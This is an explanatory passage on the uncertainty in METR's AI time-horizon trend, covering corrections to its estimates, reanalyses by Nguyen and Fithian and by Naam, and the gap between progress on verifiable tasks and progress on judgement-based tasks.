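METR's horizon estimates get less certain as horizons grow. Its January 2026 task set included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only five of them had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

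Errors that affect all models equally matter less for the trend, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by about four months.

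In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the results almost matched METR's chart. But they see no reason why tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same pattern, and a forecast for 2030 depends almost entirely on such tasks.

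Performance on real work may also follow a different trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal ones. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. However, four months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder tasks as the models improve.

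METR found a similar gap in its own tests between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that its staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check, so the time horizon on checkable software tasks could keep doubling through 2030 while models improve much more slowly at choosing good research questions.
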